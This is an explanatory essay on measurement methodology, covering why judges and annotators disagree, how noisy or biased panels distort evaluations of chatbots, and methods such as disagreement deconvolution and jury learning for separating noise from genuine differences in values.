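Most of the panels that researchers have used as standards weighed the considerations themselves rather than supplying only facts, and their members often disagreed. Suppose two career advisers read the same account of Ruth's priorities, and one recommends job A and the other job B. The reason they differ determines how much their disagreement damages a study that scores Ruth's choice against their advice.

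### Why judges disagree, and how to tell

| Reason | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness or chance | One adviser was tired and misread the salary | Give each adviser the same case again some weeks later |
| Different information | Only one knows that B's employer breaks its promises about overtime | Give both advisers everything that either knows, then ask again |
| Different values | One thinks free time matters more than money | See whether each is consistent across similar cases, and whether advisers with similar outlooks agree more with each other than with the rest |
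| An unclear question | One was thinking about next year, the other about the next ten | Rewrite the question to state the period |

If an adviser contradicts himself about as often as he contradicts his colleague, chance may explain all of their disagreement. When researchers share information between advisers, they should pass on the facts without the verdicts, because an adviser may otherwise defer to a confident colleague. Researchers identify differences in values partly by ruling out other explanations, so the remaining disagreement could still come from something one adviser knew that nobody thought to share.

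When judges disagree because a question is unclear, it is easy to mistake their disagreement for a difference in values. If one person always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean comforting, both will answer consistently and go on disagreeing, as Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position*. Repeating the question won't reveal the cause, so researchers have to ask people what they thought the question meant.

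Rewriting the question doesn't always reduce disagreement. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, cite a study in which annotators, the people who label data for AI systems, agreed little better about hate speech after reading a definition of it. Precise instructions can also produce agreement on the wrong thing. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recount how a UCLA team classified television programmes by how violent they were. After much work, the team got its coders to agree, but the comedy show *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category as a crime series, *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Kraus and Kroll recommend a small pilot study to find out whether people disagree because of mistakes, because of the instructions or because the task calls for personal judgment. They would keep the disagreement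 as information only in the last case. *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation* (2021) similarly argues that researchers who try to remove all disagreement from their data oversimplify it.

### How often each judge is right

Suppose two advisers give the same advice to 75% of a long list of clients. If each client has one right answer, the advisers are equally good and their mistakes are independent, we can work out how good they are. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so if each is right with probability a:

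a² + (1 − a)² = 0.75

The solution is a = (1 + √0.5) / 2, or about 0.85. The equation has a second solution, about 0.15, because two advisers who were usually wrong would agree just as often. By the same calculation, the clinicians who agreed 71% to 77% of the time about ChatGPT's replies would each be right 82% to 87% of the time.

Someone who always chose the right job would match one adviser's advice 85% of the time, so 85% is the noise ceiling, or highest possible score. The advisers' 75% agreement with each other is too low to use as the ceiling because it reflects mistakes by both advisers.

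The 75% agreement rate doesn't show that the disagreement comes from mistakes, though. Suppose advisers never make mistakes, but on every case 85% of them lean one way because of their values and 15% lean the other way. Two advisers picked at random would still agree 75% of the time. The table compares the two situations, assuming clients' values are divided the same way as the advisers'.

| | Only mistakes | Only values |
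|---|---|---|
| Two advisers agree | 75% | 75% |
| An adviser repeats his own advice | 75% | 100% |
| A majority of seven advisers is right | for 99% of clients | for about 85% of clients |

A researcher who asks each question only once can't tell these situations apart. Asking the same advisers again can reveal the difference, and it costs much less than recruiting a large panel.

### How a poor standard hides a real improvement

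Now suppose a chatbot moves 10 users in every 100 from the wrong job to the right one and does no harm to the others. The researcher scores their choices against a panel that is right for a share a of users. When the panel is right about someone the chatbot helped, the study records a gain. When the panel is wrong about her, the study records a loss, because she has moved away from the panel's answer. So:

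gain shown = a × 10 − (1 − a) × 10 = (2a − 1) × true gain

If the panel is right for 85% of users, the study shows a gain of 7. If it is right for 60%, the study shows a gain of only 2, and would need roughly 25 times as many users to detect it as confidently as a gain of 10. If the panel is right for half of users, the study shows no gain.

If researchers knew the panel's accuracy, a, they could divide the measured gain by (2a − 1) to recover the true gain. But this works only if the panel is no more likely to be wrong about the people the chatbot influences than about anyone else. That condition would fail if the chatbot and the panel both overrated salary. Suppose the chatbot moves ten people from the right job to a better-paid wrong one, and the panel prefers the better-paid job for eight of them. The study would show a gain of 6 when the true result was a loss of 10.

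### What averaging more judges can fix

The usual remedy for unreliable judges is to average more of them. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k judges:

R = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here r is the reliability of a single judge, which we can think of as the correlation between the scores of two judges from the same pool. With seven judges and r = 0.3, R is 2.1 / 2.8, or 0.75, so the average scores of two separate panels of seven would have a correlation of 0.75. The formula also explains the result Jafari and colleagues got when they averaged their three psychiatrists' scores for "boundaries", and it implies that they would have needed 32 psychiatrists to reach a reliability of 0.75.

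Averaging reduces careless errors because one judge's high score tends to cancel another's low one, but it doesn't cancel differences in values. Suppose 60% of advisers would put money first in Ruth's position and 40% would put free time first, and Ruth agrees with the 40%. A single adviser picked at random has a 60% chance of marking her choice wrong. The chance rises to 71% for a majority vote of seven advisers and 98% for a vote of 101. The larger panel is much more reliable, but only at reporting the majority's preference, as Mill's majority rule would. Researchers could at least publish the split along with the verdict, much as Yudkowsky wanted an AI to leave options open when the "spread" was wide.

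### Separating slips from settled opinions

Gordon and colleagues devised the disagreement deconvolution to remove noise from a set of judgments while keeping real differences of opinion. They wanted to find each annotator's "primary label", the one he would give most often if he judged the same item repeatedly without remembering his earlier answers. To estimate how often people depart from it, they looked at items that the same person had labelled twice. The algebra is the same as for the two advisers, except that each annotator is compared with himself.

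Gordon and colleagues applied the method to online comments that several annotators each had labelled as toxic or not. On comments where the annotators were split about six to four, people who saw the same comment twice changed their answer 29% of the time, which implies that about 18% of the labels were slips. For a comment that six out of ten annotators called toxic, they estimate that 54% of labels are settled verdicts of "toxic" and 28% are settled verdicts of "not toxic". Without the slips, the split is roughly 66 to 34, so most of the disagreement remains.

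Developers usually test a toxicity detector against the majority label, and a detector that always predicted the majority would get a perfect score of 1. The same detector scored 0.73 against each annotator's own primary label, on a scale where 0.5 means guessing. Working out which meaning of a word a sentence uses leaves much less room for opinion, and a perfect predictor of the majority scored 99.7% on that task, though on a different measure, accuracy. Toxicity detectors that look nearly perfect may therefore produce labels that many people firmly reject.

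The correction is partial. Gordon and colleagues checked their estimates on comments that the same annotator had labeled three or more times, using each person's most frequent answer as the reference, and the method closed about 27% of the gap in accuracy. It also treats every change of answer as a slip, though they acknowledge that a fact-checker may answer differently because he noticed another part of the article, and might accept either answer. Ruth could go back and forth between A and B for the same reason.

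### Choosing the jury openly

Even with a perfect estimate of who disagrees, developers must decide whose opinion their system should follow. Most take the majority view of whoever labeled the data. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) propose that developers choose a jury instead. A developer might ask for six women and six men, with three jurors from each of four ethnic groups. The system learns how each annotator tends to judge, draws many juries that fit the description, predicts every juror's verdict and reports the median jury's result.

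On a toxicity scale from 0 to 4, Gordon and colleagues' model was off by 0.61 on average when predicting individual annotators' ratings, compared with 0.90 for a standard model that makes one prediction for everyone. A version that knew only the annotators' demographic groups was off by 0.81. Most of the improvement therefore came from learning about individuals, which is a reason for caution about methods such as Bartels's simulated votes that rely on people with similar demographic traits. When Gordon and colleagues asked online moderators to design juries, the moderators included 2.9 times as many non-White jurors as the original data implied, and their juries changed 14% of the verdicts.

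The system can also search for the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its verdict. This would be a useful check on medical panels too, since their ratings can depend on who serves on them. But somebody still has to choose the jury, and another group of moderators might have chosen a different one.

### People's own consistency as a ceiling

Predicting one person's answers doesn't require a panel, but individuals are inconsistent too. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes the simulations of 1,052 Americans that encouraged Earp and colleagues. A revised version of the paper, which uses newer models, reports that participants repeated 79.5% of their answers to a long-running national survey after two weeks. The best simulation that hadn't trained on other people's answers to the same questions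 used a two-hour interview and the person's answers to other questions, and it matched 72.8% of participants' original answers.

The simulation matched 72.8%, which is two-thirds of the way from the score for always giving the most common answer (59.3%) to the person's own consistency (79.5%). This seems a fairer measure than dividing 72.8 by 79.5 and saying that the simulation was 92% as good as the person, because by the same division always giving the most common answer is 75% as good. A simulation that knew only demographic facts matched 60.4% and covered almost none of that distance.

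The 79.5% isn't a strict ceiling either. If every question had two options and people's slips were independent, someone who gave her usual answer about 88% of the time would repeat 79.5% of her answers, and a simulation that always gave her usual answer would match her about 88% of the time. The exact figure would differ because many of the real questions had more options. Some participants may also have remembered their first answers, which would make them look more settled than they were, and others may have changed their minds for good reasons.

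In games where participants divided real money, none of these simulations did better than predicting the average choice for everyone. Inconsistency can't fully explain this, because on the retest participants matched their own earlier choices more closely than the simulations did. Two hours of talking about their lives apparently didn't reveal much about how they would treat a stranger when money was at stake. A retest also can't show that an answer is right, however stable it is.

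### Ratings that are not settled preferences

Developers train many language models on people's ratings of their replies, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many of these ratings don't reflect a preference the person held before being asked. One annotator gave three different scores, 10, 50 and 100 out of 100, to the same exchange, in which a user said hello and an AI offered to help. Another rated a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor 100 for harmfulness and a reworded version 0.

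Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish genuine preferences from preferences that people construct on the spot, responses with no preference behind them, and faults in the task. An annotator gave an AI's neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model a score of 87 on one occasion and 54 on another. The answer can seem balanced or evasive, and his score probably depended on how it struck him at the time. Such a rating contains some information about what he cares about, but the greeting scores contain almost none.

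The researchers chose these striking cases because they were inconsistent, but most ratings were reasonably stable. In one dataset, the same person's scores for nearly identical exchanges differed by 15 points or more in 20% of pairs. In another, ratings of equivalent requests differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases.

The inconsistency also leaned in one direction, so averaging may not remove it. In the second dataset, the less consistent half of the annotators rated requests 13 points less harmful on average, and leaving out highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that unstable ratings distort the result. But an annotator who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to contradict herself, so strict people will tend to look consistent. A developer who removed the inconsistent annotators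 might also remove more lenient values along with the noise. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether such filtering leads to better models.

### A separate standard for each judge

If judges are consistent but have different values, a developer could model each of them separately. *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) uses about 3,100 scores that technical and business experts gave to 307 product ideas, which AI systems had generated from patents. The experts used the same rubric, but their agreement on exact scores was often no better than chance. The researchers then asked language models to predict an expert's scores, giving some models examples of that expert's earlier scores and others examples from different experts.

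The models that had seen the expert's own scores usually came closer to that expert's ratings. For example, one expert gave an idea for customising medical records 2 out of 5 for innovativeness. The personalised model also gave it 2, while the pooled model gave it 4. The two models described the idea in much the same way but differed in how much novelty they required. Differences in strictness don't fully explain the personalised models' advantage, because they were also better at identifying which ideas an expert had rated in their top half, for five of the six qualities. The exception was innovativeness, perhaps because the experts' standards for it were comparatively similar.

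Personal information added much less in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, where Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) tried to predict which AI reply people would choose. They used ratings from 1,396 people in one of the datasets that Ghafouri and colleagues analysed. Information about the individual improved predictions by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of the whole group improved them by 1.11 points. People did differ in stable ways, especially in how much they liked long replies, but Chen and colleagues had a median of six conversations per person, too few to measure those differences well. An expert's strictness also affects the scores a model has to predict, but it doesn't affect which of several replies someone likes best.

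A standard fitted to Ruth alone doesn't count her as wrong for being in a minority. But it reflects her mistakes as well as her values, so a chatbot that helped her correct one of those mistakes would get a lower score.

### Can a panel at least rule options out?

A panel that disagrees about the best option might still identify bad ones. If seven advisers can't agree whether job A or job B is better for Ruth, but all of them reject job C, she has a good reason to avoid C. This is a much easier task for the panel, and under favourable assumptions the method works extremely well. If each adviser would wrongly reject a good job 15% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, all seven would reject it fewer than two times in a million.

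Unanimity is uncommon, however. Gordon and colleagues cite a study in which three professional fact-checkers all agreed on only half of the web pages they judged. In another, a majority of coders labelled 5% of 24,000 tweets as hate speech, but all the coders applied that label to only 1.3%. Ordinary carelessness is enough to cause this. If each of seven advisers correctly rejects a terrible job 85% of the time, all seven will reject it only 32% of the time. Allowing one dissenter raises this to 72%, and the panel would still wrongly reject fewer than one good job in 10,000. But the dissenter may be the adviser whose vote the client most needs, because he alone shares her values.

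A panel can also be unanimous because nobody with a minority view is on it. If 40% of people would see the point of job C, a random panel of seven has only a 3% chance of including none of them. That chance rises to 32% if 15% of people would see it, and to 70% if 5% would. A panel would need 59 advisers to have a 95% chance of including someone from that 5%. Requiring unanimity therefore protects small minorities much less reliably than large ones.

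A shared bias does more damage, because it breaks the assumption that the judges' mistakes are independent. Suppose none of the advisers has ever worked part-time, and this leads all of them to reject the same one in twenty good jobs. The panel will wrongly reject at least 5% of good jobs, whether it has seven members or seventy. Adding advisers with the same background would make the verdict look stronger without making it more accurate. Jury learning has a similar weakness, since taking the median of many juries corrects errors about a few jurors but is less effective against errors that affect most of them.

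None of the four tests for disagreement would detect this bias, because the advisers agree. Detecting it requires comparing their advice with something outside the panel, such as the experience of people who took the part-time jobs. In Karen Quinlan's case, only her survival showed that the doctors' shared forecast was wrong. Judges from another country or profession provide a weaker check, since they may have learned from the same textbooks.

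Asking the advisers for their reasons also helps. If all seven reject job C because the employer has stopped paying wages, Ruth can check this, and it would be a reason against the job whether she cares more about money or free time. If they all say that nobody ambitious would take it, that reflects their own ambitions. A researcher could reasonably mark a chatbot down for steering people towards the employer who doesn't pay. But this test couldn't show whether the chatbot had helped Ruth choose between jobs A and B, because both would pass it.
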